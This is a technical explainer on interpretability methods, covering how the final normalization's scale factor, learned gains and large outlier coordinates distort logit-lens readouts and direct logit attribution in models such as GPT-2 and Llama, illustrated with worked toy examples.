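# How final layer normalization and outlier dimensions distort logit-lens readouts

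## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into words

The logit lens takes a language model's hidden state, the vector of numbers it holds partway through its computation, and passes it through the model's own last two steps to produce a ranking of words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, and researchers use it to follow how a prediction forms from layer to layer. The first of the two steps is a normalization, which rescales the vector, and the second is a matrix, which converts it into one score per word. During training, the model applies these steps only to vectors from the final layer. Vectors from other layers can be quite different, and in many models a few of their coordinates are far larger than the rest. The ranking therefore partly reflects the two steps rather than the hidden state being studied.

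### From a token to a prediction

A language model such as GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but computes with vectors of only 1,600 numbers. An embedding matrix first replaces each token with such a vector, and each of the 48 layers then adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, written $h$.

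Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the hidden state at any layer therefore equals the token's embedding plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to that point. In the usual "pre-LayerNorm" design, each block normalizes its own copy of the stream before working on it, but the stream itself stays unnormalized, so nothing holds its coordinates to a common size until the end of the network.

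There the model applies its final normalization and then the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying a token's row with the normalized state, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Only differences between logits matter here. If every logit rises by 5, no probability moves.

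### The two normalizations

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to speed up and stabilize training. For a vector with $d$ coordinates it computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those coordinates, and then

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j (h_j-\mu)^2}$$

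The gain $\gamma$ and the normalization bias $\beta$ are learned, one number of each per dimension. By default they start training at 1 and 0. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root, which prevents division by zero.)

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little to LayerNorm's success. Their RMSNorm leaves it out:

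$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j h_j^2}$$

In experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that RMSNorm omits both the mean subtraction and the learned bias. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while the Llama and Qwen families of open models use RMSNorm. The scale factor is the denominator in each formula, which is $\sigma$ for LayerNorm and the RMS for RMSNorm.

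LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different results for $h = (0, 2, 1, 1)$, with every gain at 1 and no bias. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so LayerNorm gives $(-1.41, 1.41, 0, 0)$. The root mean square is 1.22, so RMSNorm gives $(0, 1.63, 0.82, 0.82)$. Doubling all four coordinates changes neither result, because the numerator and denominator both double. Adding 1 to all four changes only the RMSNorm result.

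Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of dimensions. In general, normalizing a $d$-dimensional vector gives it length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain is applied. This removes the original hidden state's length, so a lens that uses the final normalization gives the same readout for a long vector and a short one in the same direction.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that one can permanently fold the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias into neighbouring weight matrices, since they are linear operations or constants. The division can't be folded in this way because its scale factor depends on the hidden state, so the model has to compute it afresh every time.

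### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The logit lens applies these last steps to a hidden state $h_\ell$ from any layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Versions of the logit lens differ in what "norm" includes. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) normalized the state but left out the learned gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* writes the lens as $W_U h_\ell$, with no normalization. Current code usually includes the full normalization, with the learned gain. For example, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the final normalization and the unembedding from the weights of Llama and Qwen models and tracks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across layers.

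The 2020 post ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top-ranked token at every second layer. The tokens improved roughly with depth. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and layers after those gave better candidates. After "GPT-3, an", middle layers ranked words like "enormous" and "massive" first. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and later a comma, converging on the model's actual output, which was wrong because the text continues with "billion".

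The top-ranked tokens show only a small part of a distribution over 50,257 tokens, so the post also tracked the rank of the model's final top token. In most cases, that token ranked near the top by the middle of the network. The third measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The divergence between each layer's distribution and the final output fell smoothly with depth after a single large jump at the first layer.

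Nothing in the definition of a transformer guarantees that the logit lens will work. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate the vector at every layer. All the information would survive, but the unembedding would turn it into gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. First, every layer computes $x + f(x)$, where only $f$ is learned, so passing the vector on unchanged is the easy default and the coordinate system tends to stay the same. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. One change of size $a$ adds $a^2$ to the penalty, while the same change in $n$ equal steps adds $n(a/n)^2 = a^2/n$, so the penalty is smaller for many small adjustments than for one big one.

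The post's findings do not quite fit this account. If the stream changes only gradually, early layers should still resemble the input token, but after just one layer the readout looked more like the final output than like the input. A reader then pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance and that the plots measured it only from the output's end. Measured from the input's end, the jump was far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of about 50,000. The input seemed to be erased partly because of the chosen measure.

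In another of the post's examples, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low at that position until the very last layers. The earlier layers may hold "plasma" in a form that the unembedding cannot read, or attention may not fetch the word from its first occurrence until the last layers, in which case the low rank is accurate. We cannot tell which from the readout alone. The lens is also less dependable on some models other than GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it often fails to give plausible predictions on the open models GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

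### One logit, term by term

Written out for a single token $v$, the lens is a weighted sum over dimensions. With $s$ for the scale factor and $W_{vi}$ for the entry of the unembedding in row $v$ and column $i$,

$$z_v = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \gamma_i\, h_i\, W_{vi} \;+\; b_v, \qquad b_v = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i W_{vi}$$

This is the RMSNorm form, where $b_v$ is zero. For LayerNorm, $h_i - \mu$ takes the place of $h_i$.

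A toy model makes the expression concrete. It uses RMSNorm, has four dimensions and knows three tokens. The row for "the" is $(1,0,0,0)$, so "the" reads only dimension 1. "Paris" reads only dimension 2 and "Rome" only dimension 3. The gain is 1 on dimensions 2 to 4. The gain on dimension 1 does not matter yet, because the hidden state is $h = (0, 2, 1, 1)$ and the first coordinate is zero. Dividing by the scale factor of 1.22 gives these results:

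| Token | Dimension it reads | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| "Paris" | 2 | 1.63 | 61% |
| "Rome" | 3 | 0.82 | 27% |

Dimension 4 doesn't contribute directly to any token's logit, but its value of 1 affects the probabilities through the scale factor. If that value were 0, "Paris" would get about 63 percent. Without any normalization, the logits would be 0, 2 and 1, and "Paris" would get 67 percent. Both changes alter the probabilities but not the ranking, because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot reorder them.

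Each part of the expression can distort a readout. The scale factor is a single number shared by all tokens, and it depends on every coordinate, including those unrelated to the words of interest. The gain weights each dimension by an amount learned for last-layer states, but an earlier layer may use the same dimension differently. The constant $b_v$ favours some tokens over others by the same margin regardless of the hidden state. The coordinates $h_i$ may also differ greatly in size.

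Researchers describe that unevenness with three easily confused terms. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance across tokens is far larger than that of the others. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates that appears only at particular positions or tokens, such as the first token of a text. Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Researchers measure it by averaging the cosine similarity between random pairs of states. A rogue dimension with a large mean can produce anisotropy, because all states then share a large component in the same direction. But anisotropy is a property of the whole set of vectors, and it can arise without a dominant coordinate.

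### Zero updates, and two senses of distortion

The lens has an exact interpretation in terms of the layers it skips. Belrose and colleagues write the work of one layer as $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $F_\ell$ is the update that the layer adds. Applying this repeatedly up to the last state $h_L$ gives the model's actual output logits in terms of any earlier state:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

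Setting every update in the sum to zero gives the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the readout as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* compares it to interrupting the model mid-thought.

The algebra is exact, but zero is a strange value to choose for the later layers' contribution. Belrose and colleagues point out that this contribution may be far from zero *on average*, and that the network may rely on the average as a fixed offset. Suppose that in the toy model the later layers add $(0, 0, 3, 0)$. The final state is then $(0, 2, 4, 1)$, the logits are 0, 0.87 and 1.75, and "Rome" is the top prediction at 63 percent, although the lens had shown "Paris". If the later layers added those 3 units because of something in this particular text, the model's prediction changed after this layer, and the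 lens showed the earlier one. If they add the same 3 units for every text, the prediction did not change, and the lens underrates "Rome" every time because it leaves out a constant that the rest of the network relies on. The readout at that layer is identical in both cases.

"Distortion" can therefore mean that a readout differs from the model's final output or that it misrepresents what the layer holds. In the first version of the toy case, the readout differs from the final output but correctly shows that the layer favoured "Paris". A device that printed "Rome" at every layer would always match the final output but would hide that an earlier layer favoured "Paris".

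Passing the second test still does not establish that the model uses what the lens displays. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these tools for non-experts, cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Only an intervention, such as deleting a direction from the hidden state and checking whether the output changes, can test for use.

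Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. The clearest evidence comes from two corrected versions of the logit lens. The tuned lens adds a map before the readout at each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applied it to a model reading symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-symbol probabilities the experimenters knew. At early to middle layers, the lens came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did. Training never used the true probabilities, so the extra accuracy had to come from the hidden states. A test against the final output would have counted those readouts as errors.

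*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tuned lens can miss a model's intermediate steps. The paper tests Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as one where the model must reach "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens produced "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The plain logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Overall, the tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth but recovered the fewest intermediate steps. The paper's Jacobian lens, which applies an averaged derivative of the later layers before the readout, recovered the most. It matched the output worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the plain logit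 lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as desirable because they did not design their lens to anticipate the output.

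## Division by the norm: how one large coordinate shrinks every other signal

Multiplying a whole hidden state by a positive constant leaves the readout unchanged, because the scale factor is multiplied by the same constant and the division cancels it. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ under the root makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but this matters only for vectors very close to zero.

### Hidden states grow with depth

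Hidden states get much longer as they pass through a network. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and found that the state's norm, or length, rose by about 4.5 percent per layer, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase between layers 5 and 41. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured increases of 4.3-fold in GPT-2 Small and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analysed, but only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B.

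StefanHex and TurnTrout think normalization itself causes the norm to grow. Each block receives a normalized copy of the stream, without the stream's length. A block would need that length to write the exact negative of an earlier vector and cancel it. It is easier to write new content slightly larger than the old, which reduces the old content's share of the total. The weights support this account. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and the MLPs of layers 30 to 43 produce growing outputs even from random inputs of a fixed size. But in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls for part of the way, which the account does not predict unless those models can anticipate the scale factor.

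*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler argument. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. To overwrite that sum, the next layer has to write a vector of about the same length.

This growth affects comparisons between layers, though it doesn't distort the lens by itself. Suppose an early layer writes a vector that favours "Paris", no later layer changes that vector, and the scale factor then becomes 4.3 times larger. The vector's contribution to the "Paris" logit is 4.3 times smaller in the final output than in the early readout. The early readout correctly shows which token the layer favours, but it overstates how much that preference will contribute to the final logit.

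For the same reason, the size of a layer's update matters only relative to the size of the stream it is added to. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays much lower in later layers, except for the last few.

### When one coordinate grows alone

Growth in a single coordinate does not cancel. In the toy model, the hidden state was $(0, 2, 1, 1)$, and the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" were read from dimensions 2 and 3. If the first coordinate is instead 20 and the gain on dimension 1 is zero, that coordinate cannot contribute to any token's logit, but it still raises the scale factor from 1.22 to $\sqrt{406/4} = 10.07$.

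| Token | Logit, $h_1 = 0$ | Probability | Logit, $h_1 = 20$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 12% | 0 | 30% |
| "Paris" | 1.63 | 61% | 0.20 | 37% |
| "Rome" | 0.82 | 27% | 0.10 | 33% |

The coordinates for "Paris" and "Rome" have not changed, but the readout is now almost uniform. Its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 1.31 to 1.58 bits, just below the maximum of 1.585 for three tokens. Dividing all logits by a larger number has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, in this case by a factor of 8.2.

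This shrinking does not change the order of the tokens, so ranks are a safer basis for conclusions than probabilities or entropies. If a later layer removed the large coordinate, "Paris" would jump from 37 to 61 percent. A researcher who dates a model's decision to the layer where a token passes 50 percent would then choose that layer, even though "Paris" had ranked first all along.

With LayerNorm, even the order of the tokens can change. The large coordinate raises the mean from 1 to 6, and subtracting the new mean pushes the coordinates for "Paris" and "Rome" below zero. Their logits become −0.49 and −0.62, so "the" ranks first with a logit of 0. This is mostly an artefact of having only four dimensions. In a state with 1,600 dimensions, all about 1 in size and with mixed signs, raising one of them to 200 moves the mean by only about 0.125, but it raises the scale factor from 1 to 5.1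 because the coordinate enters it squared. LayerNorm can also change the order because it adds its normalization bias after the division, so the bias makes up more of each logit as the scale factor grows.

### Neurons that work through the scale factor

Trained models contain neurons whose main effect is to change the scale factor. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP that adds a fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have unusually large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons.

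To find entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and computed how much the results varied across the vocabulary. If they barely vary, the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, and a shift shared by all logits doesn't change the softmax output. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so such a neuron should keep them through training only if it is useful in some other way.

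This other way is possible because the unembedding, which maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, barely passes on some directions in the residual stream. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength with which the matrix passes each one on. In GPT-2 Small, the strengths drop close to zero from around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these. Dimension 4 of the toy model is such a direction. Raising that coordinate from 1 to 5 increases the scale factor from 1.22 to 2.74 and lowers the probability of "Paris" from 61 to 46 percent.

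To test whether the neurons act through the scale factor, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They ran this test twice for each neuron. In one run, LayerNorm recomputed the scale factor after the replacement, which gives the neuron's total effect. In the other, they held the scale factor at its original value, which gives only the effect of the neuron's direct contribution to the logits. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text.

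The two runs differed greatly for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. The scale factor accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma, so entropy neurons in those two families must also work in other ways.

One neuron in GPT-2 Small had a strong effect on repeated text. When a 100-token passage was repeated, capping the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent. On repeats that occur naturally in web text, the drop was up to 20 percent. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when a confident prediction is right and preventing a large loss when it is wrong.

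Because these neurons sit in the last layer, a readout taken just before that layer leaves out their effect and can look more confident than the final output, even if both rank the tokens identically. Entropy neurons do not explain every difference in confidence, though. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found a large overlap between the entropy neurons of base models and those of their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons could not account for the difference in confidence between the two.

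### Direct logit attribution and its frozen scale

Direct logit attribution measures how much a single attention head or MLP contributed to a prediction by projecting that component's output onto the unembedding. The last hidden state is a sum of component outputs, so without the division by the norm, the logits would split into one part per component. The scale factor in that division depends on all the components together, so the method keeps its value from the original run and treats it as a constant.

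In the version of the toy model where the first coordinate is 20, suppose one component wrote all 20 units. The gain on dimension 1 is zero, so direct logit attribution assigns this component an effect of 0 on every token. But removing it would raise the logit of "Paris" from 0.20 to 1.63. Stolfo and colleagues point out that standard attribution could easily miss entropy neurons for this reason.

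The size of the error follows from the algebra. Write $a_v(x) = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i W_{vi}$ for the logit that a vector $x$ would give token $v$ without any division. Let $c$ be the component's output, $r$ the rest of the last hidden state, $s$ the original scale factor and $s'$ the scale factor once $c$ is gone. The component's direct effect is the logit with it minus the logit without it:

$$\frac{a_v(r + c)}{s} - \frac{a_v(r)}{s'} \;=\; \frac{a_v(c)}{s} \;+\; a_v(r)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

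Direct logit attribution keeps the term $a_v(c)/s$ and drops the other. (For LayerNorm, the mean subtraction must first be folded into the weights.) The dropped term contains the logit from everything else in the model, which can be much larger than the component's own contribution. For example, if the rest of the model gives the correct token a logit of 15 and removing a head lowers the scale factor by 0.5%, the dropped term is about −0.075. If attribution assigns the head 0.15, the head's true direct effect is half that.

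Normalization also spreads a component's influence to tokens it never wrote to. In the original toy state, removing the 2 units for "Paris" raises the logit of "Rome" from 0.82 to 1.41, because the scale factor shrinks. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum dynamic, in which each component can gain only at the expense of the others. The paper treats freezing the scale factor as a correction, because if the remaining components grow when one is removed, the change in output understates the removed component's contribution. Freezing prevents that compensation. It therefore gives a reasonable measure of what a component itself wrote, but it incorrectly predicts how the output would change without that component.

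Freezing the scale also doesn't break probabilities down into parts, because softmax mixes the logits again. *IG-Lens* (2026) integrates through the normalization instead of freezing it, which splits the change in a token's probability across layers into parts that add up exactly.

### GPT-2 without the division

Baroni and colleagues measured the attribution error by building versions of GPT-2 without this division. They replaced the standard deviation in every LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average across tokens, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model irreparably, so they replaced one normalization at a time, first those before the MLPs and then those before attention, and trained the model briefly after each step. They also added a penalty to discourage differences in the standard deviation between token positions. The penalty's target excluded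 the first token and the end-of-text token, where GPT-2 has much larger standard deviations.

The procedure took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. On held-out text like the fine-tuning data, the loss was 0.067 higher for Small and 0.025 higher for XL than for ordinary GPT-2 models given the same additional training. More training did not close the gap. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the XL version's average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, but its median loss was only 1.09, compared with 1.01. A very small number of sequences caused the high average. Many of them probably contained characters missing from the fine-tuning data, since the problem disappeared once the experimenters filtered out sequences with such characters. The division thus seems to do little for ordinary predictions but protects the model when an unusual input produces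 a very large state.

To test direct logit attribution, Baroni and colleagues ran 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens through GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the attributed effect on the correct next token with the direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the last hidden state and recomputing the normalization. The average gap was 49 percent of the average direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. The gap was 0 in a model given extra training to work without LayerNorm, and 58 percent in a model given the same extra training with LayerNorm intact, so the training alone does not improve attribution.

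The zero follows from algebra, because a constant scale factor makes the dropped term vanish. Only the 49 percent is informative, and it applies to the logit of a single token, where the dropped term can include a large contribution from the rest of the model. Normalization also does not cause every failure of this kind. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two prompts, was no more accurate in the models without LayerNorm.

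Baroni and colleagues also used these models to test entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three with their averages lowered the entropy of the output by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the version without LayerNorm, the same three neurons still had large weights and still wrote to directions that the unembedding barely maps to the logits, but disabling them changed neither measure because the scale factor was fixed and they had no other way to affect the output.

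The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Their confidence neurons no longer worked, which explains only part of the change. When the experimenters disabled the top three confidence neurons in a GPT-2 Small that had received the same additional training and still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

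### Why a frozen or missing scale is sometimes harmless

An earlier study found very little harm from omitting normalization, though an error of 49 percent may seem large enough to invalidate many published results. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and studied how it comes to prefer end years above 32. They multiplied the outputs of heads, MLPs and single neurons by the unembedding, without any normalization. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favoured precisely the years after the start year.

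They then checked the results with a method that keeps LayerNorm in place. They gave a component the input from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, let the change affect the logits only through that component's direct path, and recorded how much the model's actual logits changed. For the three most important neurons in MLP 10, the pattern across start and end years was essentially identical to the lens result, and only the magnitudes differed. The same was true for the sum of the top ten neurons.

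The derivative of the normalization shows when to expect this. For RMSNorm, a small change $c$ in the state changes the normalized state, before the gain, by

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(c - (\hat h \cdot c)\,\hat h\right)$$

where $\hat h$ is the hidden state scaled to length 1. The formula removes the part of $c$ that points along the state and divides the remainder by $s$. If $c$ is small and nearly perpendicular to the state, almost nothing is removed, and the normalization amounts to division by a single number. Leaving it out then changes the size of the result but not its pattern across tokens. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) relies on this for Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3, which all use RMSNorm. The paper treats the omitted derivative as close to a rescaling at each generated token, and checks the approximation with a tuned lens.

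The greater-than study met these conditions fairly well. A single neuron is a small part of the state, and swapping its input for that of a similar sentence changes the state even less than deleting the neuron would. Hanna and colleagues also compared many year tokens with one another, so a common factor did not affect their conclusions. Baroni and colleagues removed the entire output of a head and measured the absolute effect on one token, which is where the dropped term causes the largest error, so the two results are compatible. Attribution can usually show which of several similar tokens a small component favours, but it does not reliably show how many logits the component contributed, and a result near zero does not mean that the component has no effect.

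### Vectors close to zero

Some researchers apply the full lens, including the normalization, to vectors that are not complete hidden states, such as the output of a single attention head. The normalization scales a small output up to the length of a whole state, so a head that barely affects the model can produce a confident readout.

Even this stretching fails for extremely short vectors. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to gradients, which describe how training would change a model's weights. In one example, the gradients would make GPT-2 Medium answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". The longest vectors, with norms up to 1.2, had "Paris" as their top token. Vectors with a norm of 0.001 gave a comma, "the" and "and", the same tokens that a vector of zeros gives.

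The cause is $\epsilon$, which is 0.00001 in GPT-2. A vector of norm 0.001 with 1,024 dimensions has a mean square of about $10^{-9}$, ten thousand times smaller than $\epsilon$. The normalized vector therefore has about a hundredth of its usual length, and nearly all of the readout comes from LayerNorm's constant bias. Katz and colleagues solved this by normalizing each vector before applying the lens. The readouts then contained more words related to "Paris" and fewer unrelated fragments such as "VIDIA". But a gradient with a norm near zero hardly changes the model, and the normalized readout doesn't show this, so they coloured each cell of their plots by the vector's original norm.

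## The learned gain and bias of the final normalization

In the toy model, a first coordinate of 20 flattened the readout but favoured no word, because the gain on dimension 1 was zero. If that gain is 0.5 instead, the readout ranks "the" first. The scale factor is still 10.07, so the logit for "the" is $0.5 \times 20/10.07 = 0.99$, while "Paris" and "Rome" stay at 0.20 and 0.10.

| Gain on dimension 1 | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
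|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 1 | 76% | 13% | 11% |

The gain controls how much a large coordinate adds to the logits. It cannot undo the shrinking of the other coordinates, because the model applies the gain after the division. The logits of "Paris" and "Rome" differ by 0.10 in every row, compared with 0.82 when the first coordinate was zero. Since the gain weights each dimension separately, it can also change the order of the tokens, so looking only at ranks does not avoid the distortion.

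### Gains fitted to the last layer

Training fits the final gain only to last-layer states. Suppose dimension 1 is always about 20 in the toy model's last layer. Training could cancel the shrinkage with a gain of zero on dimension 1 and gains of 8.2 on dimensions 2 and 3. "Paris" and "Rome" would return to their old logits of 1.63 and 0.82, and the large coordinate would have no effect on the final predictions.

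The same gains distort a readout from an earlier layer where the coordinate has not grown yet. The state there is $(0, 2, 1, 1)$ and the scale factor is 1.22, so the logits become 13.4 and 6.7, and "Paris" gets 99.9 percent instead of 61. The extra confidence comes entirely from gains that compensate for a large coordinate this layer doesn't have.

A gain can also be too small for an earlier layer. Training might give dimension 1 a gain of 0.05 and leave the others at 1, so that a coordinate of 20 in dimension 1 has the same effect as a coordinate of 1 in another dimension. If an earlier layer holds $(2, 1, 1, 1)$, "the" has the largest coordinate of the three words and would rank first with 52 percent under equal gains. With the gain of 0.05, it ranks last with 20 percent.

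In general, training fits $\gamma_i$ and $W_{vi}$ to the values that $h_i/s$ takes in the last layer. If $h_i/s$ is typically five times larger in an earlier layer, dimension $i$ typically has five times as much influence on a readout from that layer as on the model's final output.

The final gain is still useful for earlier layers. If a layer writes a coordinate and no later layer changes it, the final gain is the weight that the coordinate will eventually receive. But the final gain does not show how much the coordinate matters to the layers in between, because each of them reads the stream through a normalization with its own gain.

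### The gains of Llama, Qwen and Gemma

How badly the final gain fits earlier layers depends on its values. Nobody seems to have published these values for current Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Anyone can read them from the downloadable weights, but papers that analyse normalization gains mostly report other properties of the gains.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) counts how many dimensions have exactly the same stored gain. In Llama-3.2-1B, at most 345 of the 2,048 gains in any one normalization share a value. In an early version of TinyLlama, at most two do. These counts include the final normalization, so its gain can't be a single constant, which would act only as a temperature. It must weight some dimensions more than others, but the counts don't show by how much. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen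 and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that high gains and biases in the final normalization help enlarge the few last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs.

Further training can move the final gain by very different amounts in different models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) post-trained a Llama and a Qwen model for 500 steps with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that score well. For each set of weights, the paper compared the squared distance moved to the prediction for a random walk. The final gain's squared distance was about three times the prediction in Llama and a tenth of it in Qwen. If a researcher reads a base model and its post-trained version through their own final normalizations, part of the difference between the readouts may come from the gain. Reading both through the same normalization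 and unembedding would rule this out.

As *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) explains, Gemma 2 multiplies by 1 plus the stored weight, while Llama and Qwen multiply by the weight itself. In Gemma 2, a stored weight of 0 means a gain of 1, and a stored weight of −0.5 means a gain of 0.5. Code that treats Gemma's weights like Llama's would remove a dimension with a stored weight of 0 from the readout and flip the sign of a dimension with a stored weight of −0.5.

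The gains alone don't show which dimensions matter most, because each gain $\gamma_i$ affects the logits only through its product with column $i$ of the unembedding. Doubling $\gamma_i$ and halving that column leaves every logit the same. A dimension with a gain of 0.5 can be very influential if its unembedding column has large entries.

### Folding the gain into the unembedding

To work with this product directly, one can move the gain out of the normalization and into the unembedding. Let $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For RMSNorm,

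$$z = W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{h}{s}$$

The matrix $W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ is the unembedding with each column multiplied by that dimension's gain. In the toy model, the row for "the" changes from $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$. The normalization then only divides, and all logits stay exactly the same.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and the folded matrix can absorb this step too:

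$$\sum_i \gamma_i W_{vi}(h_i - \mu) = \sum_i \big(\gamma_i W_{vi} - m_v\big)h_i, \qquad m_v = \tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j \gamma_j W_{vj}$$

Subtracting each token row's own average, $m_v$, removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal from the readout. This leaves the logits unchanged only for LayerNorm. In an RMSNorm model, that direction contributes to the logits like any other, so subtracting $m_v$ would change them. By contrast, subtracting the average row of the whole vocabulary from every row leaves the output probabilities unchanged in both kinds of model, because it shifts all logits equally.

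*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) folds every gain in Llama 2 into the matrix that follows it. The interpretability library TransformerLens does the same by default when it loads a model, and the folding function in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module also folds the biases unless the user turns this off. Folding does not change an ordinary lens readout as long as the code does not apply the gain a second time.

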